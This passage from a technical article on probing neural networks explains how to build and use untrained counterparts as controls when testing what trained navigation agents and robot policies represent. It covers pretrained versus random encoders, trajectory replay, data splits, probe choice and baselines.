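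A probe may also score well where the last two rows predict a low score. A trace of 0.001 is small, but a simulated network has no noise to hide it, so a probe with enough examples could in principle recover it despite the much larger traces of recent steps. More often, a good score comes from a shortcut that lets the probe predict a fact about the past from the present. For example, places near the start of an episode may look alike, or the agent may tend to be far from the start when it is close to the target. An untrained counterpart on the same replayed trajectory has the same shortcut available, so its score shows how much the shortcut helps the probe.

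### Vision networks in a virtual laboratory

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, ran the most direct test of how much spatial information random visual features contain. Rodents have cells in and around the hippocampus that fire at one location (place cells), near a wall (border cells), or when the animal faces a certain way (head-direction cells), and neuroscientists usually see these cells as the basis of navigation. Luo and colleagues suspected that such cells might appear in any sufficiently complex network, including one with no spatial task.

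The experiment used a virtual laboratory 6.29 units wide and 10.81 deep, in which an agent could move within a 2 by 2 unit square. At each of 289 points on a 17 × 17 grid, the agent took 24 pictures, one every 15 degrees, for a total of 6,936. Two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, processed the pictures, as did a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and lets every patch influence every other. Each network came in two versions, one pretrained on object recognition and one with random weights. None had a recurrent memory, and they processed the views one at a time, without their order, so the experiment concerns only the visual encoder.

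The probes were linear regressions with a penalty on large weights. They predicted the agent's two coordinates, its heading and its distance from the nearest border. In the main comparison, Luo and colleagues fitted the probes on 30% of the locations, about 87, and tested them on the rest. They expressed the error as a fraction of the side of the square, so 0.05 means 5% of the side. Always guessing the centre would miss the location by about 0.4 on average.

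All the networks, including the three untrained ones, beat both random guessing and a fixed middle value on location, heading and border distance. Luo and colleagues present the errors in charts and describe the untrained VGG-16 as accurate, though less so than the trained one. The untrained transformer also did well, which they find especially striking because a transformer has much less built-in preference for neighbouring pixels than a convolutional network. So the grid structure of convolution helps, but random features can carry spatial information without it.

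Probing was easier here than it usually is with navigation agents because the training and test locations were close together in the same room. They lie on a grid whose points are 6% of the room's side apart. With 30% of the points in the training set, a test location away from the edge has a 94% chance of having at least one training point among its eight neighbours. The probe therefore mostly had to interpolate between nearby views, and features that preserve distances are very good for that. A probe tested in unseen rooms, as in iSEE, has no nearby training views to interpolate between. The baselines also ignore the image, so they don't show how much better a random network is than the raw pixels.

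#### Random units that look like place cells

Luo and colleagues then applied the criteria from the neuroscience literature to individual units. A unit counted as border-like if it scored above 0.5 on a measure of how far its average activity near one of the four walls exceeded its activity in the centre. For head direction, they measured how strongly a unit's activity favoured one of the 24 headings. For place cells, they looked for compact regions of high activity, from 10 pixels on the activity map up to half the square. Many units in the pretrained VGG-16 met one or more of these criteria, and most of these had mixed responses, for example to both place and direction. Untrained networks also contained such units.

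To test whether these units mattered for the probes, Luo and colleagues ranked them by how well they met each criterion, removed a growing share from the top of the ranking, and fitted new probes to the remaining units. Removing even a large share had very little effect, and removing the same number of units at random gave similar results. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original probe reduced decoding accuracy more, though decoding was still possible. Spatial information was spread over many units, and those that looked most spatial had no special role in carrying it. Luo and colleagues label none of these removal charts as coming from an untrained network, so the result mainly concerns trained ones.

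eLife's editors judged the findings important but the evidence for the main conclusion incomplete, and the three reviews published with the paper explain why. One reviewer suspected that the walls of the virtual box had strong, distinctive edges, which simple oriented filters could use to identify each position, and doubted that the result would generalise to other rooms. The same reviewer pointed out that place cells in rodents persist in the dark, whereas a purely visual network would lose them. Another asked about grid cells, which fire at many locations in a regular pattern and which the paper leaves out. This reviewer also objected that fitting a probe to spatial labels in effect turns an object-recognition network into a spatial one.

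The third reviewer, whose objection bears most on probing, argued that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising, and that the existence of a control does not show that the real observations are no better than the control. To show that, Luo and colleagues would have to compare how strongly units are tuned in the brain and in the network. Several of the network's units also appeared to be visual. The border units, for example, seemed to respond to the view of a wall from a particular angle, while many border cells in animals do not depend on the direction the animal faces.

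Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering a null hypothesis and had not tried to model the brain, so they should not have to reproduce every finding about it. They defended linear probes as standard practice and noted that the probes also worked on untrained networks, which they took as a sign that the readout alone did not explain the results. They planned further experiments with blurred images and different environments. eLife marks this version of the paper as not revised.

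The probes' success on untrained networks is a weak reply to the objection that their scores come mostly from the pixels and a flexible readout, because those would also produce high scores on random networks. A probe fitted to the raw images would have addressed the objection better. But the reviewers' doubts mostly concern what the study implies about brains. People who probe artificial agents need only the narrower result that random visual features can support good predictions of location and heading, and that random units can pass standard tests for spatial cells.

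### What this means for claims about single units

Papers on networks trained for navigation often describe individual units by their spatial tuning. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) plots each unit's average activity against the simulated animal's location and reports units that resemble grid cells and border cells. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes place-like output units and boundary-tuned recurrent units in a network trained to keep track of its position. Such maps accurately describe what the units do, but attributing them to training also requires counting how many units in an untrained copy meet the same criterion on the same trajectory.

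The trained and untrained networks have to be probed on the same trajectory because movement alone can change what a unit appears to respond to. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, trained an unsupervised model on images seen by a simulated animal. The type of cell that developed depended only on how the animal moved.

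A measure of tuning strength is more useful for this comparison than a pass/fail test. *Time Makes Space*, a study of recurrent networks that process continuous sensory experience, calculates how much each unit's activity reveals about location. About 80% of the active units scored above 5, while the inputs averaged 0.29, so it is implausible that the units merely copy their inputs. This gap doesn't show whether the tuning comes from training or architecture, but the same measurement on a randomly initialised copy of the network would.

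Searching through many units also produces matches by chance. Suppose a fact has one value per episode, such as the agent's initial distance from the target, and there are 42 episodes, as in iSEE's validation rooms. Among 512 unrelated units, we should expect about one to have a correlation with that fact of at least 0.46, positive or negative. If the researcher reports only that unit, the match will look like a discovery. The best unit of an untrained network, selected by the same search, is a fairer baseline than a correlation of zero.

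## Choosing which parts stay random: pretrained or random encoder

An untrained network's score depends a good deal on its visual encoder, which need not be random. Many navigation agents start with an encoder pretrained on photographs, so anyone building the control has to decide whether to keep those weights.

### The possible counterparts

An agent's encoder can have random weights, pretrained weights, or weights that changed during navigation training along with the rest of the agent. Its memory can be random or trained, which makes six possible networks.

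| Encoder | Random memory | Trained memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random | fully random counterpart | policy trained on a frozen random encoder |
| Pretrained and frozen | partly random counterpart | ordinary agent with a frozen pretrained encoder |
| Trained with the policy | trained agent's encoder with a fresh memory | agent trained end to end |

The difference between two probe scores isolates a single cause only if the two networks have the same architecture and differ in only one part. The next table lists the useful comparisons.

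| From the score of | subtract the score of | to measure the effect of |
|---|---|---|
| pretrained encoder, trained memory | pretrained encoder, random memory | the memory's navigation training |
| pretrained encoder, random memory | random encoder, random memory | the encoder's pretraining, as seen through a random memory |
| pretrained encoder, trained memory | random encoder, random memory | pretraining and navigation training at once |
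| pretrained encoder, trained memory | frozen random encoder, trained memory | the encoder's pretraining, as seen through a trained memory |
| end-to-end agent | random encoder, random memory | navigation training of encoder and memory at once |
| end-to-end agent | its own trained encoder, random memory | the memory's navigation training |

Networks with a random memory need no training, but a trained memory on a frozen random encoder requires training the policy again from the beginning. A researcher can't attach a finished agent's memory to a different encoder, because the memory's input weights fit the features of the encoder it was trained with.

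A fine-tuned encoder starts from pretrained weights and keeps learning with the policy, so its untrained control can use either the pretrained weights or random ones. Comparing the trained agent with the pretrained control measures what navigation training added to the encoder and memory. Using the random control also includes the effect of pretraining.

### One agent with a large gap and a small one

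Suppose an ObjectNav agent has a frozen ImageNet encoder and a trained GRU, and a probe uses the agent's memory to predict whether the floor straight ahead is free. The correlations below are invented.

| Encoder | Random memory | Trained memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The gap between the agent and its fully random counterpart is 0.62 − 0.20 = 0.42. With only this control, a researcher might conclude that the agent learned to detect obstacles by navigating. But the gap shrinks to 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07 when the agent is compared with the partly random counterpart. The other 0.35 comes from ImageNet pretraining, before navigation training began.

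Both subtractions are correct, but 0.07 is the relevant figure for claims about what the agent learned by navigating, while 0.42 is relevant to the claim that the complete system, including its pretraining on photographs, represents free floor better than an untrained network of the same design.

The top right cell shows that the benefit of pretraining the encoder depends on the memory. Pretraining raises the score by 0.35 when the memory is random, but by 0.62 − 0.40 = 0.22 when it is trained. In this example, a trained memory partly makes up for a poor encoder, so a better encoder has less to add. Training the memory similarly adds 0.20 with a random encoder and 0.07 with a pretrained one. The claim that "pretraining accounts for 83% of the gap" (0.35 out of 0.42) therefore holds only when the effect of pretraining is measured with a random memory. With a trained memory, the share is 52%.

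### What iSEE's baselines leave open

In iSEE, the ResNet18 gap isolates the effect of training the memory on navigation, while the SimpleConv gap combines the effects of training the encoder and memory. Neither isolates the effect of ImageNet pretraining, which would take a ResNet18 encoder with random weights. Comparing the two random agents doesn't isolate it either, because their encoders differ in both pretraining and architecture. If the ResNet18 version scores higher, either difference or both could be responsible.

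This limits what Dwivedi and colleagues can conclude from finding no ResNet gap in their images-only PointNav test. They inferred that ImageNet features were already sufficient, but an untrained ResNet18 might have done as well, since Luo and colleagues accurately predicted location from untrained vision networks.

In the same test, the trained SimpleConv agent beat its random counterpart for the spot straight ahead. The improvement could come from the encoder, the memory or both. Testing a network with the trained SimpleConv encoder and a randomly initialised GRU would help separate these possibilities. This network and the random ResNet18 agent can both be tested without further agent training, using another pass over the recorded trajectories and a new set of probes.

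A study of robot arms that varied both architecture and starting weights shows how misleading a comparison across architectures can be. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 manipulation tasks. They tried two encoders of about the same size, a ResNet-34 and a vision transformer called ViT-S/14, and started each from random or pretrained weights. The encoder kept learning with the policy, so "random" describes only the starting point. After training, they also froze the policy's visual and language layers and fitted a probe to predict the next stretch of robot actions from the visual part of those layers' output.

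| Encoder | Starting weights | During policy training | Success | Probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | random | learns | 82.1% | 0.54 |
| ResNet-34 | pretrained | learns | 74.5% | 0.73 |
| ViT-S/14 | random | learns | 78.1% | 0.59 |
| ViT-S/14 | pretrained | learns | 97.0% | 0.81 |
| ViT-S/14 | pretrained | frozen | 77.2% | 0.24 |

With the architecture held fixed, pretraining raised R² by 0.19 for the ResNet and 0.22 for the transformer. Comparing the pretrained ResNet with the random transformer would have put the effect at 0.14, and comparing the pretrained transformer with the random ResNet would have put it at 0.27. The gap is even wider for success rate, which pretraining would appear to lower by 3.6 points in the first comparison and raise by 14.9 in the second.

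In this design, the two encoders differ in pretraining method as well as architecture. The ResNet's pretrained weights came from labelled ImageNet photographs, while the transformer's came from DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a transformer pretrained with labels to separate the benefit of DINOv2 from that of pretraining in general.

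### Training a policy on a frozen random encoder

In *Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies*, Sax, Emi and colleagues (2018) used the compute-heavy cell of the first table, a trained policy behind a random encoder, as a control and called it "random nonlinear projections". Their main agents had frozen ResNet-50 encoders, each pretrained on one of 20 vision tasks such as estimating depth or classifying objects. For the control, they drew an encoder's weights at random, froze them, and trained a policy on its output. *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019), a later paper from the project, explains that they included this control because the ResNet architecture itself, rather than the vision task, might have been responsible for the agents' success.

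Sax and colleagues measured reward in buildings that the agents had not seen in training, and compared it with the reward of a blind agent, which received the same fixed image at every step:

relative reward = (r_agent − r_min) / (r_blind − r_min)

Here r_min is the minimum reward, which serves as the zero point. A blind agent scores 1 by definition, so an agent with a random encoder that also scores 1 has gained nothing from its camera. The measure is suited to finding which features help a policy navigate. But Sax and colleagues did not fit probes to the agents, so we can't learn from the reward which facts about the room the random features contained.

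Low reward does not mean that the information is missing, as a recent experiment with Atari games shows. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) trained agents whose encoder was a three-layer convolutional network with frozen random weights. The agents had no recurrent memory and saw the last four frames of the game at once. Norton also trained the same six networks, from the same starting weights, with the encoder free to learn.

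In Pong, none of the agents with a frozen encoder reached a training score of 18 (the maximum is 21) within 50 million steps. Those with a trained encoder reached it in 2.8 to 4.6 million. Norton then fitted linear probes to the frozen encoders' output to predict the position of the ball and the heights of the two paddles. On held-out screens, R² was between 0.832 and 0.985. So a weighted sum of the encoder's output could recover the information a player needs, but the policy still learned very slowly.

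Norton traces the problem to the layer after the encoder. A random encoder turns the bright, mostly unchanging Pong screen into numbers with a large constant part and small variations around it. The paper measures this with a ratio called the offset:

offset = ‖mean(F)‖ / √(tr cov(F))

F holds the encoder's output for a set of screens, one row per screen. The ratio is the length of the average row divided by the square root of the summed variances. When it is large, each unit in the next layer tends to be either on for every screen or off for every screen. These were ReLU units, which output zero and receive no training signal when they are off. A unit that is always off therefore cannot recover through ordinary training. On unaltered screens, only 3 to 6 of the layer's 64 units still worked at the end.

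With the encoder's random weights unchanged, subtracting the average screen from every frame reduced the offset from between 23 and 33 to about 0.7. Between 59 and 63 units kept working, and the agents reached a score of 18 in 3.3 to 4.6 million steps, about as fast as agents with a trained encoder. In Breakout, the same subtraction kept more units working, but agents with frozen encoders still scored about 200 points below those with trained ones, and Norton does not know why.

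Most of these comparisons rest on one run per encoder and setting, and subtracting the average also changed the overall size of the layer's inputs. Norton added the probes after the main experiments. Even so, the Pong result suggests that a frozen random encoder used to measure the benefit of pretraining may do badly because its output is off-centre, which simple preprocessing could fix without pretraining. Sax and colleagues' control could have had this problem, since they tuned the training settings for agents that learned from raw images and reused those settings for every frozen encoder.

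A large offset could also affect an ordinary probing control, although Norton did not test recurrent networks. A GRU has no ReLU units to lose, but a large constant input would push its gates towards fixed values and so change how long each unit remembers. If the pretrained and random encoders differ in offset or scale, their random memories will behave differently for that reason too, which will affect the subtraction meant to measure pretraining. The researcher can calculate the offset in one pass over the replayed trajectories and, if it differs a lot between the encoders, add a second pair of counterparts in which both encoders' outputs have the same mean and spread.

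### Structure that comes from the encoder

The state of a random memory can look organised if the encoder before it has already organised the input. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) came across this in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, while studying a simulated robot arm that had to lift an object out of a tray. Some policies received the camera image. Others received a short code for each image from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them from the compressed code. The researchers had trained the autoencoder beforehand on 10,000 images from random movements.

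The researchers recorded each policy's last shared layer, 64 numbers per step, over three successful episodes. They reduced the 64 numbers to three with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and coloured each point by its reward. In both kinds of trained policy, states with similar rewards lay close together. Untrained policies that received images did not show a similar arrangement, but those that received the codes did, which surprised the researchers. The arrangement also appeared with four ways of drawing the random weights, two of them quite unusual.

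The untrained policy that takes the autoencoder's codes as input is a partly random counterpart, and the one that takes images is fully random. Comparing the trained policy only with the fully random one would have made structure supplied by the autoencoder look like a result of reinforcement learning.

McInroe and colleagues judged the plots only by eye, though, and fitted no probe. With 40 actions per episode, each plot has about 120 points at most. In a successful episode, the arm moves smoothly towards the object and the reward rises as it gets closer, so consecutive points will have similar rewards. The two kinds of policy also differ in architecture, with two fully connected layers in the one for codes, and three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer in the one for images. An autoencoder with random weights, feeding the same fully connected policy, would have separated the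 effect of training the autoencoder from the effect of compressing the image.

### When a pretrained encoder lacks what the task needs

The partly random counterpart is the stricter control if the pretrained encoder supplies what the probe has to predict, but the encoder may not supply it. For the last row of the robot-arm table, Chen and colleagues froze the DINOv2 encoder and trained only the rest of the policy. Success fell from 97.0% to 77.2%, and the probe's R² fell from 0.81 to 0.24. The same transformer, trained only on the robot task with no pretraining, reached an R² of 0.59.

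Chen and colleagues conclude that frozen features retain much less of the detail that matters for action. That is plausible, but a trained layer between the encoder and their probe compresses the 256 image patches of each camera view into 48 vectors. The detail may be present in DINOv2's output and lost in that layer. Probing DINOv2's patch outputs directly would settle this.

For a navigation agent with a frozen encoder, a similar shortfall could be mistaken for a failure to learn. The memory cannot contain more about the current image than the encoder passes on, so if the encoder has discarded a fact, the trained agent and its partly random counterpart will both score low. The training gap will then be near zero, however well the memory has learned to use what it receives. A probe on the encoder's output can show whether the encoder discarded the information or the memory received it and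 didn't keep it.

If the encoder was fine-tuned, a reader could make the opposite mistake and attribute the encoder's effect to memory. A counterpart with the original DINOv2 weights and a random memory may show a large gap even if most of it comes from fine-tuning the encoder. In Chen and colleagues' policy, which has no recurrent memory, adapting the encoder raised R² by 0.57. Pairing the fine-tuned encoder with a fresh random memory shows how much of a navigation agent's gap remains when only the memory differs.

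### Building the counterpart

#### Initial weights

"Random weights" should mean weights that this agent could have started training with. The safest way to get them is to build the network with the agent's own training code and a new random seed. Training code often replaces a library's default initialisation, which can change how long an untrained memory retains information. A GRU assembled by hand, even one of the right size, may therefore not match any network the training run could have started from.

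A step-0 checkpoint, saved before the first update, is even better in one respect because it contains the weights the trained agent started from, so all differences between the two are due to training. Norton's comparison of frozen and trained encoders has this property. But a step-0 checkpoint is only one random draw, and many projects don't save it. Rerunning the setup code with the original seed can recreate it if the code and library versions haven't changed. Fresh draws are still needed to find out whether that one was typical.

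Loading errors can turn one counterpart into another without warning. Some model constructors load ImageNet weights by default, so an encoder that should be random ends up pretrained. In PyTorch, loading a checkpoint with strict=False skips any weights whose names don't match, so an encoder that should be pretrained may stay random. Comparing the weights with the trained agent's catches both mistakes. In a partly random counterpart of an agent with a frozen encoder, every encoder weight should match, and the memory's weight matrices should differ.

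#### Shuffled trained weights

Another option is to shuffle the numbers within each of the trained agent's weight matrices. This keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. Training often makes weights larger, which moves a GRU's gates away from 0.5 and changes its memory span. An ordinary randomly initialised network lacks this change, so the gap between its probe score and the trained agent's includes the effect of weight size. If the shuffled network scores as high as the trained one, the sizes alone may account for the result.

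A shuffled network keeps the weight sizes that training produced, so it should be used alongside an untrained network, not in place of one. A GRU usually stores the weights of its three gates in one large matrix. Each gate needs its own shuffle, because shuffling the whole matrix would mix weights that training had given different sizes. Swapping whole units along with all their incoming and outgoing connections only renumbers the memory and doesn't change what the network computes. Shuffling can also make the recurrent matrix amplify its input until most units are stuck near −1 or 1, which a histogram of the memory states will show.

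#### Normalisation statistics

Many encoders contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each channel and divide by a standard deviation. During training, these layers calculate both from the current batch of images and keep running averages for later use. Freezing the weights does not stop PyTorch from updating these averages unless the layer is also in evaluation mode, so a "frozen" ImageNet encoder may have changed during navigation training. The partly random counterpart should therefore take its encoder from the trained agent's checkpoint, including the running averages, and not from a fresh download of the ImageNet weights.

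In a fully random encoder, the batch normalisation layers store means of 0 and variances of 1, so they do almost nothing in evaluation mode, and activations in a residual network can grow from block to block. Leaving the network in training mode is worse, because the features of each frame then depend on the other frames in the batch. A reasonable compromise is to keep the random weights fixed, pass images from the training rooms through the network to set the stored means and variances, and then switch to evaluation mode. The paper should report this step, because the random encoder has then learned from the data, though only the mean and variance of each channel. Group and layer normalisation avoid the issue because they normalise each image separately and store no statistics.

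Some agents also normalise their raw observations with a running mean and variance, which the random counterpart should copy from the trained agent. Norton's result in Pong shows that subtracting the average image can make a large difference to a random encoder.

#### The goal embedding and other small layers

An ObjectNav agent also has a goal embedding and may have another small trained layer between the encoder and memory. Dividing the agent into only encoder and memory doesn't specify whether these other parts should be trained or random. Dwivedi and colleagues describe the encoder and the GRU in their random models but do not mention the goal embedding.

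A random embedding still gives each category its own list of numbers, so a probe can distinguish a search for a bowl from a search for a sofa in an untrained network. The embedding's scale matters more, because PyTorch draws the values with a standard deviation of 1. If the image features are much smaller, the goal will dominate the random memory and make facts about the image harder to read. Copying the trained embedding and any intermediate layers into the counterpart, and resetting only the GRU, measures the effect of training the memory alone. Resetting them all is also legitimate, but the gap then reflects the training of everything after the encoder.

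#### How many draws

Random encoders of the same design can differ greatly. The offsets of Norton's 24 random encoders in Pong ranged from 18.8 to 44.4. A fully random counterpart needs new draws of both the encoder and the memory, while a partly random one needs new draws of only the memory and the other reset layers. Each draw requires one replay of the trajectories and one set of probes.

Trained networks take more compute than random ones. Sax and colleagues trained three to eight seeds for each combination of features and task, and their roughly 800 policies took 109,639 GPU-hours, about 137 GPU-hours each. Chen and colleagues used a single training seed throughout, so the difference between 77.2% for the frozen DINOv2 encoder and 78.1% for the transformer trained from scratch could easily be due to chance.

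## Recording, probing and comparing the two networks

Once the counterpart is ready, choices about how to record the two networks, probe them and compare their scores can still create or hide a training gap.

### Replaying the same trajectories

Recording each network while it navigates by itself is a problem because an untrained agent hardly explores. If it can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop, and its random policy gives each action about the same probability, it will end the episode after about four steps on average. If the researcher disables the stop action, the agent wanders near its starting point. If the researcher always executes the most probable action, the agent may spin on the spot or push against a wall.

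*Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (Adamczyk, 2025) studies a simpler case, in which an untrained network without memory moves a point through open space. The network outputs similar actions for nearby positions, so at first the point moves in nearly a straight line. Repeated runs from the same start add little variety, and the point often fails to get through a narrow hallway. This toy model has no camera, so we can't use it to predict what an untrained agent would do in a building, but it gives another reason to expect monotonous recordings.

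Different paths also produce different labels. Suppose the target is visible in 30% of the trained agent's frames and 2% of the untrained agent's. A probe that always answers "no" is right 70% of the time for the trained agent and 98% of the time for the untrained one. R² also depends on the labels, because it measures error relative to their spread. If the distance from the start has a standard deviation of 3 metres on the trained agent's paths, a typical error of 0.2 metres gives an R² of 0.996. If the untrained agent stays so close to its start that the standard deviation is only 0.2 metres, the same error gives an R² of 0.

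Replaying fixed trajectories avoids both problems. The researcher stores the images, sensor readings, goal, actions and simulator labels of each path once, then feeds the inputs to every network in order, resetting its memory at the start of each episode. Many agents also receive their previous action as an input. During replay this has to be the recorded action, because the inputs would no longer match if each network received the action it would have chosen itself. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) also give every model the recorded action sequence. Their models predict how an environment will respond to actions.

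Researchers can quickly catch most replay errors by replaying one of the trained agent's own episodes and checking that its action probabilities match those from the live run. If they don't, the likely causes are different image preprocessing, memory that was not reset, or dropout (randomly switching off units during training) left on.

### Whose path to replay

Wijmans and colleagues replayed the trained agent's own paths, and iSEE used paths steered by a person. Paths can also come from an expert planner or a random exploration policy.

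The trained agent's paths cover the situations it normally meets, so they are suitable for testing what its memory holds while it navigates. But they also reflect its decisions. If the agent turns towards a sofa as soon as it recognises one, the recorded turn carries information about the sofa into the untrained counterpart's input. This can raise the counterpart's score and make the training gap look too small.

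Expert paths are easy to generate and reproduce. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* draws random pairs of points in a scene, computes the shortest path between them and takes ten intermediate poses from it. But the distance to the target falls steadily along such a path, so a probe can estimate that distance from the starting distance and the number of steps taken. Shortest paths also contain no wrong turns and few collisions or returns to earlier places.

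Experts and agents visit different states, and the difference can matter. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) trains an agent to follow spoken-style route instructions, with extra rounds of training on states that the agent reaches through its own actions. In a control run with the same number of steps and settings, the expert chose every action, so the extra rounds added only states on the reference route. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from the states visited rather than the additional training steps. Probing an agent only on expert paths may therefore miss the states that its own mistakes lead to.

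A person can produce rare events on purpose, and a random policy can cover the space widely. To reach many different states, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps with random actions that change gradually. With either method, the trained network may receive sequences unlike any from its training, which can lower its score and again shrink the gap.

A sensible design uses the trained agent's paths for the main result and a second set of paths with wider coverage as a check, and reports the two results separately. If the study has several trained agents, each should contribute the same number of paths to a common pool that every network then replays.

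### Splitting the data by scene

The next step is to split the recordings into training and test sets for the probe. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a random split of frames puts near-copies of the test data into the training data. The probe can then copy the label of the most similar training frame. This also works well with random features, so it may hide a real difference between the trained and random networks.

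Splitting by episode removes the near-copies, but two episodes in the same kitchen still share its furniture. To support claims about unfamiliar buildings, all episodes from one scene have to go into the same part of the data. The test scenes should also be new to the agent. Otherwise, the trained network may recognise rooms from its navigation training, and the gap between the two networks will partly reflect its memory of those rooms.

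The choice of split can greatly change a probe's results. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) probed robot-arm policies that take images and language instructions. The probes predicted a score based on whether and how soon an attempt would succeed. On the RobotWin benchmark, probes on the policy Pi0.5 reached an average R² of 0.87 on new attempts at familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, R² was −0.85, much worse than always predicting the average score.

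A researcher with only a few scenes can divide them into groups and hold out one group at a time. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this method on language models, with eight types of scenario as the groups, and tests each probe on a type left out of its training data.

### Fitting the probes

The probes for the different networks should belong to the same family and be tuned over the same number of settings, such as ten penalty strengths, with the best setting chosen separately for each network. That choice has to use scenes set aside from the training data. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) follow this rule when comparing pretrained and random vision networks as predictors of human brain activity. They fix the layers in advance and choose all fitting settings without using the test responses.

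#### Linear or nonlinear

A linear probe is a natural choice for agents such as those in iSEE, whose policy and value layers are also linear. If a linear probe can decode a fact from the memory state, these layers could also use it directly. A nonlinear probe can decode information stored in a more complicated form, but it can also do more of the computation itself.

A more complex probe tends to help the untrained network more than the trained one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared the first layer of ELMo, a trained language model, with an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word embeddings, which makes it a partly random counterpart in our terms. The probes predicted which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. With the simplest probe, the trained network scored 89.7% and the untrained one 79.9%, a gap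 of 9.8 points. A probe with a hidden layer raised the scores to 92.5% and 86.5%, narrowing the gap to 6.0 points.

The choice of probe can reverse the result of a comparison. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) adds a training target to a network that predicts future states. In the Two-Room environment, this made position harder to read with a linear probe but easier with a small neural network. The researchers take this to mean that the network encodes position better but in a more entangled form.

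A high score from a linear probe doesn't establish that the network has a neat internal coordinate for the fact. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that the same score could come from a rich, random-like expansion of the input, in which the fact is one of many things that a weighted sum can recover. The paper also measures how much of the variance in a network's activity is related to the probed facts. Trained encoders had far more of this variance than their random initialisations. But within one model family, larger encoders gave better probe scores even though a smaller share of their variance was related to the facts.

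A low linear probe score is also limited evidence that a network lacks the information. *LCLA* (2026) trains a navigation policy to imitate the internal state of a teacher with access to exact distances. Linear probes for those distances in the learned state gave R² values near zero, yet the learned state and the teacher's led to the same steering direction 84.3% of the time.

It is best to run both a linear and a nonlinear probe, and to state which is the main one before looking at the results. If the gap between the trained and random networks appears with the linear probe but not with the nonlinear one, training has probably changed the form of the information more than its amount.

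#### Scale and dimension

Ridge regression, the usual linear probe for continuous quantities, penalises large weights. If an untrained memory has values ten times smaller than a trained one, the probe needs weights ten times larger, and the same penalty setting becomes 100 times as strong. The untrained network would then score worse because its values are smaller. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by standardising every feature with the mean and standard deviation of the training data. For our comparison, each network needs its own means and standard deviations. We should drop units that are almost constant, since standardising them only magnifies numerical noise. Decision trees don't have this problem because they only compare each value with a threshold.

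Two networks of the same architecture have the same number of units, so their probes take inputs of the same length. Input lengths differ when the comparison is with raw pixels or a different encoder. The researcher can then compress the longer input to 512 numbers, or adjust the probes to have similar capacity. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* takes the second approach and gives the probe for each encoder design about 3 million parameters.

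### Baselines that an untrained network does not replace

Simpler baselines help to separate what the input, the architecture and the probe contribute to the untrained counterpart's score.

| Baseline | What the probe receives | What a low score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Label frequencies | no input | success by giving the usual answer |
| Raw pixels | the last few images, reduced in size | reading the fact directly from the images |
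| Sensor inputs alone | the last few readings and actions | reading the fact directly from the sensors |
| Elapsed steps | the step number | using time as a substitute for the fact |
| Randomised labels | memory states with false labels | memorising, or a leak in the evaluation, depending on how the labels were made |

These baselines can change how we interpret a gap between the trained and untrained networks. Suppose, hypothetically, that a probe scores 0.60 on the trained agent's memory, 0.30 on the untrained agent's and 0.65 on raw pixels. The probed fact is no easier to read from the trained memory than from the images. Training seems to have helped the memory preserve information that a random memory scrambles. If the probe scored only 0.10 on pixels, it would be more plausible that training had extracted the fact from the images.

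The pixel and sensor baselines should include several recent steps, since a single frame cannot show movement. They should also use the same probe family and scenes as the main comparison. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* is a good example of matched controls. It compares its main probes with shuffled labels, a 64-dimensional random projection, the scenario text and chance, using the same data splits, classifier type and metric throughout. Probes with shuffled labels stayed near chance, and the real probes generally beat the random projection.

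In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the best Pi0.5 features reached an R² of 0.55 on unfamiliar tasks. The robot's joint and gripper readings scored 0.11 and elapsed time 0.03, but a random projection reached 0.39. Most of the score therefore did not require training, which would not have been clear from the comparisons with sensors and time alone. Zhang and colleagues did not test a randomly initialised copy of the policy.

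The low score for elapsed time may understate how well it predicts the target, because Zhang and colleagues fitted a straight line to it, while the target grows exponentially towards the end of a successful attempt. They also ran a stricter test, comparing pairs of moments from the same task and the same time step. The probe gave the higher score to the correct moment in 94% of 4,605 pairs, which elapsed time cannot explain. A navigation study can run the same test on frames from a single step, such as step 100, of different episodes, or at least give the step number to a probe that can fit a curve.

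It is also best to measure the label-frequency baseline. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers used probes to locate a signal they had injected into a language model's activity. With no signal injected, the probes still got 77 and 76 of 540 cases right at two distances, which was above chance (p = 0.014 and 0.018, from shuffling the test labels 50,000 times). A random network showed no such excess. The researchers could not find the cause, so they compare their results with this measured baseline as well as with chance. For a navigation agent, replaying the trajectories with a blank camera image gives a similar baseline for facts that only the images can supply.

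#### Control tasks and selectivity

Randomised labels are supposed to show what the probe can learn by itself, but this depends on how one randomises them. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which every word in the vocabulary gets one random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always be a verb and "run" always an adjective. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences only if it can identify the word and has memorised its label. Selectivity is then

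selectivity = score on the real labels − score on the control labels

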